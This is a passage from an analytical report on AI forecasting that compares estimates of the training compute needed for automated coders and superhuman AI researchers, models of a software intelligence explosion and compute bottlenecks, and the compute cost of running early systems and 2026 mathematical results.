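The FLOP estimate is less certain than the date, because an error in measuring past growth in effective compute changes it directly but largely cancels out of the date. If effective compute had been growing thirtyfold a year, each order of magnitude would have produced only two doublings of the horizon, and reaching the same horizon would take about six orders of magnitude instead of four. The requirement would be 100 times larger, but the date would still be the end of 2029 because effective compute would also be growing faster.

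### The shape of the trend

Forecasters disagree about how long a horizon an automated coder needs. In December 2025, the model's settings for this horizon included three years and about 125 years. Thomas Kwa of METR commented that both were complete overkill for automating enough coding that experiments and research judgement become the bottleneck. One argument for the long horizons is that real jobs depend on unwritten knowledge, which short, self-contained test tasks leave out. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, cut the required horizon from three years to one, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

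The choice matters much less if the trend is superexponential, meaning each doubling takes less effective compute than the last. The following table extends the example above.

| Required horizon at 80% success | FLOP, every doubling equally hard | FLOP, each doubling 10% easier than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3 × 10^29 | 5 × 10^28 |
| One working year | 5 × 10^30 | 1 × 10^29 |
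| 125 working years | 1 × 10^33 | 4 × 10^29 |

If every doubling of the task length a model can handle is equally hard, raising the required length from a month to 125 years multiplies the compute requirement by more than 3,000. If each doubling is 10% easier than the last, the same change multiplies the requirement by only about eight, because the task length becomes infinite after compute grows by 3.3 orders of magnitude.

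Kokotajlo and his colleagues favour a superexponential trend on theoretical grounds. They expect that some AI system will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, and a horizon that doubles at a steady rate would never reach that point. This argument shows that the doublings must speed up at some point, but not when, and that could be long after an automated coder exists. The data don't settle the question either. The trend did steepen after 2024, but so did trends on other benchmarks where nobody expects superexponential growth, and Kokotajlo thought the rapid scaling of reinforcement learning was the more likely cause.

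METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), also by Kwa, reports that changing only the setting for how much easier or harder each doubling of time horizon gets could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine this setting precisely. On a three-year project, for example, it is unclear whether the AI is supposed to get as much feedback from a manager as a person would.

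### A model with eight parameters

Kwa's alternative has eight parameters in place of the AI Futures Model's 33 and doesn't use time horizons. Its central quantity is f, the fraction of AI research and development that AI can do:

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln H))

C is compute, S is the efficiency of methods, f is the share of the work AI can do, and H is the effective compute at which that share is half. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 towards 1 but never reaches it, and v sets its steepness. People do whatever AI cannot, so research labour is worth 1/(1 − f) times what it would be without AI. S therefore improves faster, which raises f.

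Kwa put f between 25% and 50% in January 2026. He assumed that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. He also assumed that S grows fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold a year until 2029, with slower growth afterwards. The median simulation reached 99% automation in 2032.

Kwa doesn't give a training requirement, but his inputs imply one. In the middle of his ranges, 99% automation takes about two million times as much effective compute as was used in January 2026. Multiplying Grok 4's training compute by that factor gives about 10^33 FLOP with the methods of early 2026. At the extremes of his ranges, the increase could be as small as a thousandfold or more than ten-billionfold.

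The requirement looks very high for a date only six years away because effective compute would be growing at least 13-fold a year. Kwa also chose several conservative assumptions, ruling out superexponential growth, full automation, and any way around a task that AI cannot do. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or somebody deliberately slowed it. That conclusion seems too strong for a model he built in about 15 hours, mostly on educated guesses. A member of the AI Futures team thought the model was implausibly confident that 99% automation would come before 2040.

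### The forecast of November 2026

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had moved to a similar view of time horizons and gave more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2 and thought an automated coder would correspond to about 20. If the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, it will grow from 1 to 19 in 21 months, so the uplift would reach 20 in the spring of 2028. If the threshold is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by only about five months.

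The project's forecasts then changed sharply. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of that much acceleration by November below 4%.

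All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Such a system could replace all of a company's human researchers, which makes it a more demanding milestone than an automated coder. Before the update, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, and he gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

They used several methods to reach the 2027 estimate. Keeping only the AI Futures Model simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up gave a median of February 2027. Extending the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028.

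The filtered simulations are the least convincing of these. A model that gave an observation less than a 4% chance is probably wrong somewhere, and the runs that match may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. The evidence is also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR thought that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. But the simpler extrapolations don't depend on the model, and most of them also point to 2027.

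This forecast gives no FLOP figure, but its date limits how much physical compute training could use. If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year from GPT-6 Astra's level, a run in September 2027 would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. If the largest data centres keep doubling in capacity every seven months, a developer that devoted the largest one to a single run for 100 days might manage about 3 × 10^28 FLOP by late 2027. If the forecast is right, the requirement with 2027 methods is no higher than that.

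### Comparing the estimates

The last column below shows each figure adjusted to 2026 methods, assuming methods improve threefold a year. The figures for the automated coder and for 99% automation come from the worked examples above, because neither forecasting group published a FLOP requirement.

| Target capability | Method | Training FLOP | Base year of methods | With 2026 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
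| Transformative model | Cotra's medium-horizon anchor | 3 × 10^34 | 2020 | 4 × 10^31 |
| All cognitive tasks | Davidson, from Cotra's anchors | 10^36 | 2020 | 10^33 |
| 21,000 tokens of convincing scientific text | Direct Approach, original constants | 1.5 × 10^34 (upper bound) | 2022 | 2 × 10^32 |
| 21,000 tokens of convincing scientific text | Direct Approach, corrected constants | 6 × 10^31 (upper bound) | 2022 | 7 × 10^29 |
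| Transformative AI | Barnett's adjusted estimate | 10^32 | 2023 | 4 × 10^30 |
| Automated coder | One-year horizon, steady doublings | 5 × 10^30 | 2025 | 2 × 10^30 |
| Automated coder | One-year horizon, each doubling 10% easier | 1 × 10^29 | 2025 | 4 × 10^28 |
| 99% of AI research and development | Kwa's model, middle values | 10^33 | 2026 | 10^33 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 forecast, runs on trend | at most 5 × 10^27 | 2027 | at most 1.5 × 10^28 |

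The rows describe different things. An automated coder should need less compute than a system that does all cognitive work, so those figures could both be right. The Direct Approach gives an upper bound, while Barnett and Davidson give central guesses. The Direct Approach also counts only pretraining, whereas the time-horizon figures reflect everything developers do to a model.

Estimates of effective compute also can't be compared directly across forecasts, because each forecaster measures the efficiency of methods differently. In the AI Futures Model, effective compute increased 10,000-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. At the 10.7-fold yearly growth that Crox found, it would have increased only about 300-fold in the 29 months between the two releases. Using a requirement from one of these measures in a forecast based on the other would introduce an error of around 30-fold.

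The gap between Barnett's estimate and the November forecast depends largely on the assumed rate of improvement in training methods. If methods improve threefold a year, a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 2027 is equivalent to 4 × 10^29 FLOP with 2023 methods, 250 times less than Barnett's central figure. If they improve tenfold a year, the same run is equivalent to 5 × 10^31 FLOP, and the two estimates nearly agree.

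## How much capability a further tenfold of compute buys

The training requirements estimated so far are mostly for systems that match a skilled person. A developer whose system reaches that level will keep improving it, and the gain from each further tenfold rise in effective compute determines how soon the system far outperforms people. That gain also affects how precisely the requirement must be estimated. If a tenfold rise adds a lot of ability, a system that falls slightly short of transforming the economy needs only a little more compute.

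### Scales without equal steps

The common measures of AI progress can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Nobody has a scale of ability that works like the Celsius scale, on which the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30.

Researchers can measure loss exactly, but a fall of 0.02 may represent a larger gain in capability for a strong model than for a weak one. Epoch AI's capability index relies on an assumed S-shaped curve that relates a model's benchmark score to the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. Another curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently.

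Time horizons give odd results if we treat them as amounts of ability. METR measured a horizon of 293 minutes at 50% success for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that single update was a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined. Describing it as 1.3 doublings sounds more reasonable, but the data don't show that doublings are the right unit.

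Comparisons with people are easier to picture, but they have the same problem. The step from the 1,000th best programmer to the 100th best may be larger or smaller than the step from the 100th to the 10th.

### Greenblatt's conversion

*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, starts from the point where AI has fully automated research at an AI company. Greenblatt guesses that from then on, each tenfold rise in effective compute gives three times as many copies of the system, makes each copy 1.25 times as fast, and improves its rank among human professionals 20-fold. Once a system ranks first, Greenblatt extends the ranking to imaginary Earths, so a further tenfold improvement in rank makes the system as good as the best person from ten Earths.

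His median guess was that the first year after full automation would bring a millionfold rise, or six tenfold steps, through better methods alone.

| | At full automation | After a millionfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running in parallel | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed relative to a person | 50× | 200× |
| Equivalent number of workers | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Ability in AI research | About 10th best human | Best of roughly 10 million Earths |

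Greenblatt prefers a second version that replaces rank with standard deviations (SDs), a measure of how spread out a group is. It assumes that ability within a profession follows a bell curve and that each tenfold rise adds about 1.2 SDs. In a profession of two million people, someone 4 SDs above the median ranks about 63rd, and someone 5 SDs above would be slightly better than the best. Six tenfold steps would put the system about 6 SDs above the best human, which is more than the distance from the median professional to the best one.

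The two versions differ most at the top. In that profession, a gain of 1.2 SDs moves a median member from rank 1,000,000 to about 230,000, roughly a fourfold improvement. For someone already 4 SDs above the median, the same gain is a 300-fold improvement. Greenblatt suspects that the SD version is too fast near the top of the human range and the rank version too slow above it. For example, he expects the best Go program anyone could train with 10^25 FLOP would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. Yet that program might have only three to eight tenfold steps more effective compute than the first program to beat the human champion. At the rank version's 20-fold improvement per step, three steps would reach only the level of the best player from 8,000 Earths.

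The figure of 1.2 SDs comes mostly from exams. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 1.2 SDs on the law school admission test, 0.5 on the SAT and 1.9 on AP Calculus, with 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each scored about 1 SD above the previous model in competitive programming and mathematics, and Greenblatt thinks each had roughly ten times as much effective compute for reinforcement learning as its predecessor. However, exams are a poor guide to research ability, and these models were still within the human range.

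Greenblatt calls the post more speculative than his usual work and gives the figure "huge error bars". He later said he would be sympathetic to a lower figure, and that returns at the ability level of 2025 models were probably well below it. He also noted that the conversion applies to better methods and not to extra chips. Some methods only make a model cheaper or faster, so progress tends to improve ability, cost and speed together. A developer that focused entirely on ability might get 1.3 or 1.4 SDs for each tenfold rise.

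### Brains, Go and the best researchers

Brain size suggests much higher returns. Among people, a brain 1 SD (about 12%) larger goes with an IQ about 0.3 SDs higher. A brain ten times as large would be 20 SDs above average, which implies an IQ 6 SDs above average.

This calculation has several weaknesses. It takes a pattern found across brain-size differences of around 12% and extends it to a tenfold difference. Some of the correlation probably has other causes, such as ageing and harmful mutations, which can shrink a brain and also make it work less well. A developer with ten times the training compute would normally train a model only about three times as large, on three times the data, which cuts the estimate to 3 SDs. Greenblatt gives the comparison little weight, but it raises his estimate somewhat.

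The Go program AlphaGo Zero also improved quickly. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from about the strength of the 1,000th best player to somewhat better than the best. That is a gain of perhaps 1.9 SDs for less than three times the compute, or about 4 SDs per tenfold rise. But comparing two points within one run is not fair, because a model of a different size might have reached the lower level sooner. A later, larger version seems to have needed more compute to reach both levels.

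Differences between human experts can show what a standard deviation is worth in research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. The AI Futures Model assumes a smaller gap, with the choices of a researcher in the top 0.1% worth 3.7 times those of a median one. Both figures are opinions, and the best researchers may owe part of their record to getting the best projects and the most chips.

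Extrapolating these differences is even riskier. In the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kwa noted that under the model's rule, a researcher 9 standard deviations above the median would have ideas 50 times as good, and said he had no idea whether that was true. Returns may stay high throughout the human range and then fall just beyond it.

### When gains feed on themselves

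Once AI does the research, a more able system finds better methods, which raise effective compute and make the next system more able. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on a race between research judgement and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The AI Futures Model describes the race with an equation:

growth rate of S = J × X / S^β

S is the efficiency of methods, X is how many experiments the developer can carry out, and J is research judgement, or how much the developer learns from each experiment. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Judgement improves with effective compute, and m is the number of times J doubles for each doubling of effective compute. If chips and experiments stay fixed, effective compute rises only through S, so J is proportional to S^m and

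growth rate of S ∝ S^(m − β)

If m > β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If m < β, progress continues but slows down.

The model's median values are m = 0.248 and β = 0.315, which is below the threshold. A tenfold rise in efficiency then makes judgement 1.77 times as good, but the next tenfold rise takes 2.07 times as much research effort, so it takes about 17% longer. For a case above the threshold, keep β the same and raise m to 0.65, which gives about the same acceleration as the group's earlier *AI 2027* model. Judgement now improves 4.5-fold, and the next tenfold rise takes less than half as long. If the first rise takes six months in both cases, the rest follow like this:

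| Tenfold rise in efficiency | Months, m = 0.248 | Months, m = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| 3rd | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| 4th | 9.5 | 0.6 |
| 5th | 11.1 | 0.3 |
| 6th | 13.0 | 0.1 |
| Total | 55 | 11 |

In both cases the developer gains a factor of a million without adding chips, but this takes under a year in one case and four and a half years in the other. In practice the slower case would take less time than that, because developers would keep adding chips.

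The median m is close to Greenblatt's estimate when both are in the same units. If 3.1 SDs of human research ability multiply the value of a researcher's choices by 3.7, then m = 0.248 amounts to about 1.35 SDs for each tenfold rise in compute, which is below the threshold of about 1.7. The exam evidence, at around 1 SD, also puts the loop below the threshold, while the Go and brain-size comparisons, at 3 SDs or more, put it well above. These estimates are too rough to rule out either side. Of the model's simulations, 38% are above the threshold, and 17% speed up at least as sharply as *AI 2027* did.

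The value of β is just as uncertain. The forecasters describe their value as fairly aggressive, and Kwa's simpler model for METR allows values from 0.3 to 1. At 0.65, the middle of that range, the threshold would be about 3.5 SDs for each tenfold rise, which is more than Greenblatt expects.

Even above the threshold, the loop would eventually stop, because no method can make training infinitely efficient. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) assumes that efficiency can rise tenfold between 6 and 16 more times before methods approach the limit.

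### Whether experiments would run short

The equation already holds the number of experiments fixed, but it lets better judgement increase the value of each one indefinitely. Sceptics doubt this, arguing that machine learning is an empirical field and that researchers, however clever, have to test their ideas on chips.

Economists have a standard formula for this kind of shortage. With research labour L, compute K and equal weights on the two,

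pace of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative, labour cannot fully replace compute. With compute fixed at today's level, the pace cannot exceed 2^(1/|ρ|) times today's, even with unlimited labour. Epoch AI used an estimate for American manufacturing, equivalent to ρ = −0.4, which limits the pace to about six times today's. At −0.2 the limit is 32 times, and at −0.1 it is about 1,000 times.

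In a Forethought note, Tom Davidson argues that factories are a bad guide to AI research. The factory estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, whereas automating research would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. An AI workforce could also redesign research to use fewer chips, by choosing experiments better, running smaller ones and stopping failures early. Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would mean that a shortage of compute hardly matters until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. He still gave only a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

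A milder form of the objection is that compute could keep progress from accelerating even without a hard ceiling. In Davidson and Houlden's model, progress accelerates if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles efficiency, and their median estimate is 1.2 doublings. But *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that compute may account for about two-thirds of research output. Doubling the labour alone would then give only a third of the benefit, so efficiency would less than double.

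Better methods might relieve the shortage by themselves. If an improvement halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Sceptics reply that the experiments that matter must be near-frontier in size, because some methods work on small models and fail on large ones, or the reverse. ("Near-frontier" here is looser than "within a factor of ten", since Davidson's example is an experiment using 1% of a company's compute.) If the largest runs always use all the compute available, better methods don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments.

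Davidson argues that history is evidence against near-frontier experiments being the bottleneck. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer and fewer such experiments were possible. Progress in methods did not slow, as it should have if these experiments were the bottleneck.

One reader of the note replied that the tests inside each company may have grown in step with its models. Suppose a company used to spend $1 million on a model and ran 500 tests at $1,000 each. If it now spends $100 million on a model and $100,000 on each test, it still runs 500 tests, each a thousandth the size of the final run. The worldwide count can therefore fall even if every leading company runs as many tests of that relative size as before. Davidson suspected that companies' largest runs had grown faster than their own supply of chips, but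 was not confident.

The counter-reply seems right that the world total is the wrong thing to count, because companies mostly learn from their own experiments. But it shows only that the history is compatible with large tests being necessary, not that they are. Large tests were not especially scarce at OpenAI, at least. In a year, half of its estimated stock of chips at the end of 2025 could have repeated GPT-6 Astra's training about 17 times, or run about 1,700 tests a hundredth of that size.

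Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer this question with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A 1% fall in the price of chips relative to wages went with a 2.6% rise in compute per employee, which suggests that companies can easily substitute compute for labour and vice versa. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate dropped to about zero, meaning that extra labour cannot make up for missing experiments. In that case, the loop of AI improving AI would speed up only if progress would also have sped up with a constant human staff, which they find implausible.

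The second result is less reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the data cannot show what happens when that number changes. The one-third figure comes from a news report on OpenAI's spending in 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used more compute for research that year than for its final training runs. Whitfill and Wu also treat all researchers as equally good, so even a correct estimate would not show whether better judgement could get more out of each experiment, which is what m measures.

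A developer could also stop enlarging its models for a while. Each better method would then reduce the compute needed for each test at a fixed level of ability, and the number of useful tests it could run would rise again. But it might miss methods that help only in larger runs.

The speed-up at Anthropic in 2026 is the first substantial evidence from a company where AI does much of the research. Anthropic defines AI as having "dramatically accelerated" progress when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already met this definition, and calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats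 the report as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is near, but only moderate evidence that the loop of AI improving AI would then speed up on fixed compute.

Davidson's caution seems justified. Developers were adding chips throughout 2026, so the evidence does not show how the loop behaves without additional chips. AI can also give research a one-time speedup as it takes over tasks from people, even if m is below β. The 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI is too small to test the ceilings, because even the most pessimistic economic estimate puts the ceiling slightly higher.

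## Compute needed to run an early system

The compute needed to train a system doesn't include the compute needed to run it, which grows with each copy and each task. A model that took little compute to train might still need to run for so long on each problem that only a large data centre could get much work out of it. Conversely, a model that took most of a data centre to train might afterwards run in millions of copies.

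### One copy

Of the six operations per parameter that each training token takes, a finished model needs only the two that make the prediction, so

FLOP per token = 2N

where N is the number of active parameters. A model with a trillion active parameters that writes ten tokens a second therefore needs

2 × 10^12 × 10 = 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s

which is a fiftieth of Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. At 30% of its rated speed, an H100 supplies enough operations for about 30 such copies.

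The real number would be lower because a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory as it generates text, and it often spends longer fetching than calculating. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, estimated that H100s running GPT-4 reach only about 15% of their theoretical limit. A model this large also doesn't fit on one chip, so 30 copies per chip is an average across a cluster.

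Tom Davidson deliberately uses a high figure of ten tokens a second for everything a person writes, says and thinks. People read at about five tokens a second and type at just over one, so assuming fewer tokens a second for each worker could raise the estimated number of copies up to tenfold.

### How many copies the training hardware could run

Suppose a developer trains a model with N parameters on D tokens in t seconds. Its chips perform 6ND/t operations a second. If they then run the finished model at 2N operations per token, and are used equally efficiently, they produce

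6ND/t ÷ 2N = 3D/t tokens per second

The number of copies that the training hardware can run doesn't depend on the model's size, because a bigger model needs more compute per token but also took proportionally more hardware to train. Davidson's estimate for GPT-4 assumed 10 trillion training tokens and 115 days of training, which implies that the hardware could run the model at 3 million tokens a second, or 300,000 copies at ten tokens a second each.

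Holden Karnofsky's figure is a thousand times higher. His Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* assumes that the first human-level system takes 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run. The compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run several hundred million copies for a year, a workforce 5% to 10% the size of the world's working-age population.

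That number is so large mostly because the assumed training run is about a thousand times the size of GPT-6 Astra's. At the same 10^14 FLOP/s per copy, Astra's 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP would run 300,000 copies for a year. So if the first transformative system needs much less training than Karnofsky assumed, but as much compute to run, its developer will start with far fewer copies.

In 2025, participants in a course run by BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety, compared several ways of estimating the number of first AGIs. Each divides the available compute by the compute one AGI needs. The results below assume a 100-day training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP and ten tokens a second per worker.

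| Basis for the cost of one copy | Copies |
|---|---|
| GPT-3's ratio of training compute to compute per token | 10,000 |
| The brain, at 10^15 FLOP/s | 23 million |
| GPT-4's speed on an H100, slowed 100-fold for a larger model | 26 million |
| GPT-4's cost per token, with ChatGPT's 2024 traffic scaled up | 9 billion |

The lowest and highest figures are almost six orders of magnitude apart for the same training run. The BlueDot participants liked the GPT-3 ratio least because it makes compute per token rise as fast as training compute. In practice, developers use much of any increase in training compute to train on more data, which doesn't increase the compute needed to run the model. The highest figure comes from assuming that a model trained with 10,000 times as much compute needs no more compute per token. The participants' overall range was tens of thousands to hundreds of millions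 of human-professional equivalents, and most methods gave results towards the upper end.

They also allowed for a system that needs more tokens than a person to do the same work, and this factor matters most. The next table repeats the calculation for hardware that could train GPT-6 Astra in 100 days. It starts from a guess of a trillion active parameters. For comparison, DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, has 37 billion, and one outside estimate for GPT-4.5 was 830 billion.

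| Assumption | Equivalent workers |
|---|---|
| A trillion active parameters, ten tokens a second | 5.4 million |
| Chips half as efficient as in training | 2.7 million |
| 37 billion active parameters | 150 million |
| 30 times as many tokens for the same work | 180,000 |
| 1,000 times as many tokens for the same work | 5,400 |

The compute needed to run an early system could vary widely with both model size and the number of tokens. A model can only shrink so far and remain capable, but the number of tokens has no obvious upper limit.

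The participants assumed that the developer would have only about as much compute for running AGIs as it had used for training. One commenter thought this was far too low, arguing that a company whose system could do any remote job would earn more from each chip than any other customer, so it could outbid everyone and soon fill most of the world's data centres. Another replied that existing contracts tie up much of that capacity, and that a company able to outbid the whole world would already have transformed the economy. The disagreement is mostly about timing, and it involves smaller factors than the uncertainty about the number of tokens. OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so using everyone's chips instead of only its own would increase its compute tenfold at most. If, as Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* assumes, about 40% of OpenAI's compute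 already goes to inference, switching all its chips to running models would add even less.

### What longer thinking costs

Reasoning models made the number of tokens a much more important factor in the compute needed to run a system. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* tries to separate how much reinforcement learning improves a model's answers at a given length from how much it teaches the model to make good use of a much longer answer.

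Ord compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the earlier model it was probably built on. Ord plotted the reasoning model's benchmark scores against the number of tokens and drew a line through them. The earlier model's score fell slightly below that line. The vertical gap is the gain from reinforcement learning at equal length, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

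| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens, so each took about 30 times as much compute to produce. The comparison covers one pair of models from one company, and Ord had to guess which model was the base. A straight line also can't fit scores near 0% or 100%, though Ord found that a curve still attributed most of the improvement to longer answers. A more serious limitation is that the data come from the first step into reasoning models, so we can't tell from them whether later rounds of reinforcement learning had the same effect.

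Ryan Greenblatt raised a different objection in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. Models now take on bigger tasks, which take more tokens just as they take a person more hours. If a model uses twice the compute on a task that would take a person twice as long, its cost relative to a human worker stays the same. Greenblatt would therefore count only increases in that relative cost as inference scaling, and he suspects that most progress in 2025 did not come from them. He illustrated the argument with made-up data, so it remains a hypothesis about the trend.

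Greenblatt expects the cost of using a model to grow faster than the cost of using a person when a developer pushes the model beyond the tasks it handles comfortably. In areas where answers are easy to check, he guesses that doubling the time horizon might take eight times the compute. The task would also take a person twice as long, so the model's cost relative to a person would rise fourfold. Four doublings would take 4,096 times the compute and make the model 256 times as expensive relative to a person.

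These high costs don't last long for any particular ability. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27%. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million to match that. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell about threefold. Epoch roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, which would cancel a 30-fold increase in one and a half to two years. The real fall may be smaller, since distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real work.

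### Trading training for inference

If longer thinking improves a model, a developer can make up for a smaller training run by spending more each time the model works. The two estimates that Ord relied on in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* equate a hundredfold increase in training compute with a thousandfold increase in inference compute. In other words,

extra inference = (reduction in training)^1.5

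A developer that trains with a tenth of the compute then needs about 32 times as much to do each task.

Suppose a system able to do AI research takes 10^28 FLOP to train, and running it to produce one worker's output takes 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The last column gives the share of Colossus 2, the largest data centre in November 2026, that would be needed to produce the output of 10,000 workers.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Running one worker (FLOP/s) | Share of Colossus 2 for 10,000 workers |
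|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | 2 × 10^13 | 0.02% |
| 10^27 | 6 × 10^14 | 0.7% |
| 10^26 | 2 × 10^16 | 23% |
| 10^25 | 6 × 10^17 | 720% |

On these assumptions, a developer could train the system with a ninth of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra, but would need almost a quarter of the world's largest data centre to run it as a research staff. If the developer cut training compute by another factor of ten, it would need seven data centres of that size.

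The exchange rate is unreliable over so wide a range. One of the two estimates behind it comes from programs that play the board game Hex. Epoch AI also points out that a model cannot do some tasks without further training, however long it runs. Where extra inference does work, the developer usually has some way to recognise a right answer.

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to have a model attempt the same problem many times. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average, 100 independent attempts will include at least one success 63% of the time, and 500 attempts will 99% of the time. This is useful if a program can check each attempt, but almost useless if nobody can tell which answers are right. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that OpenAI's published charts for o1 were not enough to show whether its reasoning was better than this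 kind of brute force, although Ord guessed that it was.

A developer can also use a lot of compute on inference, keep the attempts that pass a check and train the next model on them. Some of the compute that would have been needed each time the system runs is then used just once, in training.

### What the first success costs

Because of this trade, a capability may first appear at a very high price per task, in a model that is much too weak at ordinary settings. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that gradually diminishing returns might matter little if a $100,000 query could solve a research problem that a $100 query could not.

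Some actual prices are available from mathematics in 2026. In the summer, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra solved ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Each cost less than $2,000 at the token prices of an existing model, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). He noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without success. In September, a stronger internal model settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). So this harder problem cost at least a thousand times as much as each of the earlier ten.

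OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives enough detail for a rough estimate of the compute. About 10,000 agents (copies of the model that could use tools and message one another) worked for up to 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens. That is 410,000 tokens a second, or about 41 per agent. With a trillion active parameters, the writing took

130 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^12 = 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP

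which is slightly less than it took to train GPT-3, and about 1/3,600 of what it took to train GPT-6 Astra. Some 1,400 H100s could have done it in the time, or 0.1% of Colossus 2.

The true figure must be higher, because the estimate leaves out everything the agents read and any code they ran. The stated cost also suggests a higher figure, since even $2 million for 1,400 chips over 88 hours would be $16 per chip-hour, several times the usual rent for an H100. But if the real total was 30 times the estimate, the effort still occupied less than 3% of the largest data centre. So the most impressive AI result with a published token count needed far less than a whole data centre, although few organisations besides the leading developers had a strong enough model or could have spared the chips.

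There is no comparable figure for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November after working with Claude. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) reports that the finished proof runs to 17.4 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean. At perhaps 15 tokens a line, writing it out once would take 260 million tokens, a five-hundredth of the Navier–Stokes total. Nearly all the compute presumably went into drafts and failed attempts, and Alpöge has not said how much they used. The post guesses that the proof took at least 1,000 times the compute of a personal project that had cost $1,300.

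Both proofs had the advantage that a computer could check them. In July 2026, METR's work on what it calls expenditure horizons examined a task closer to AI research. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people would on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

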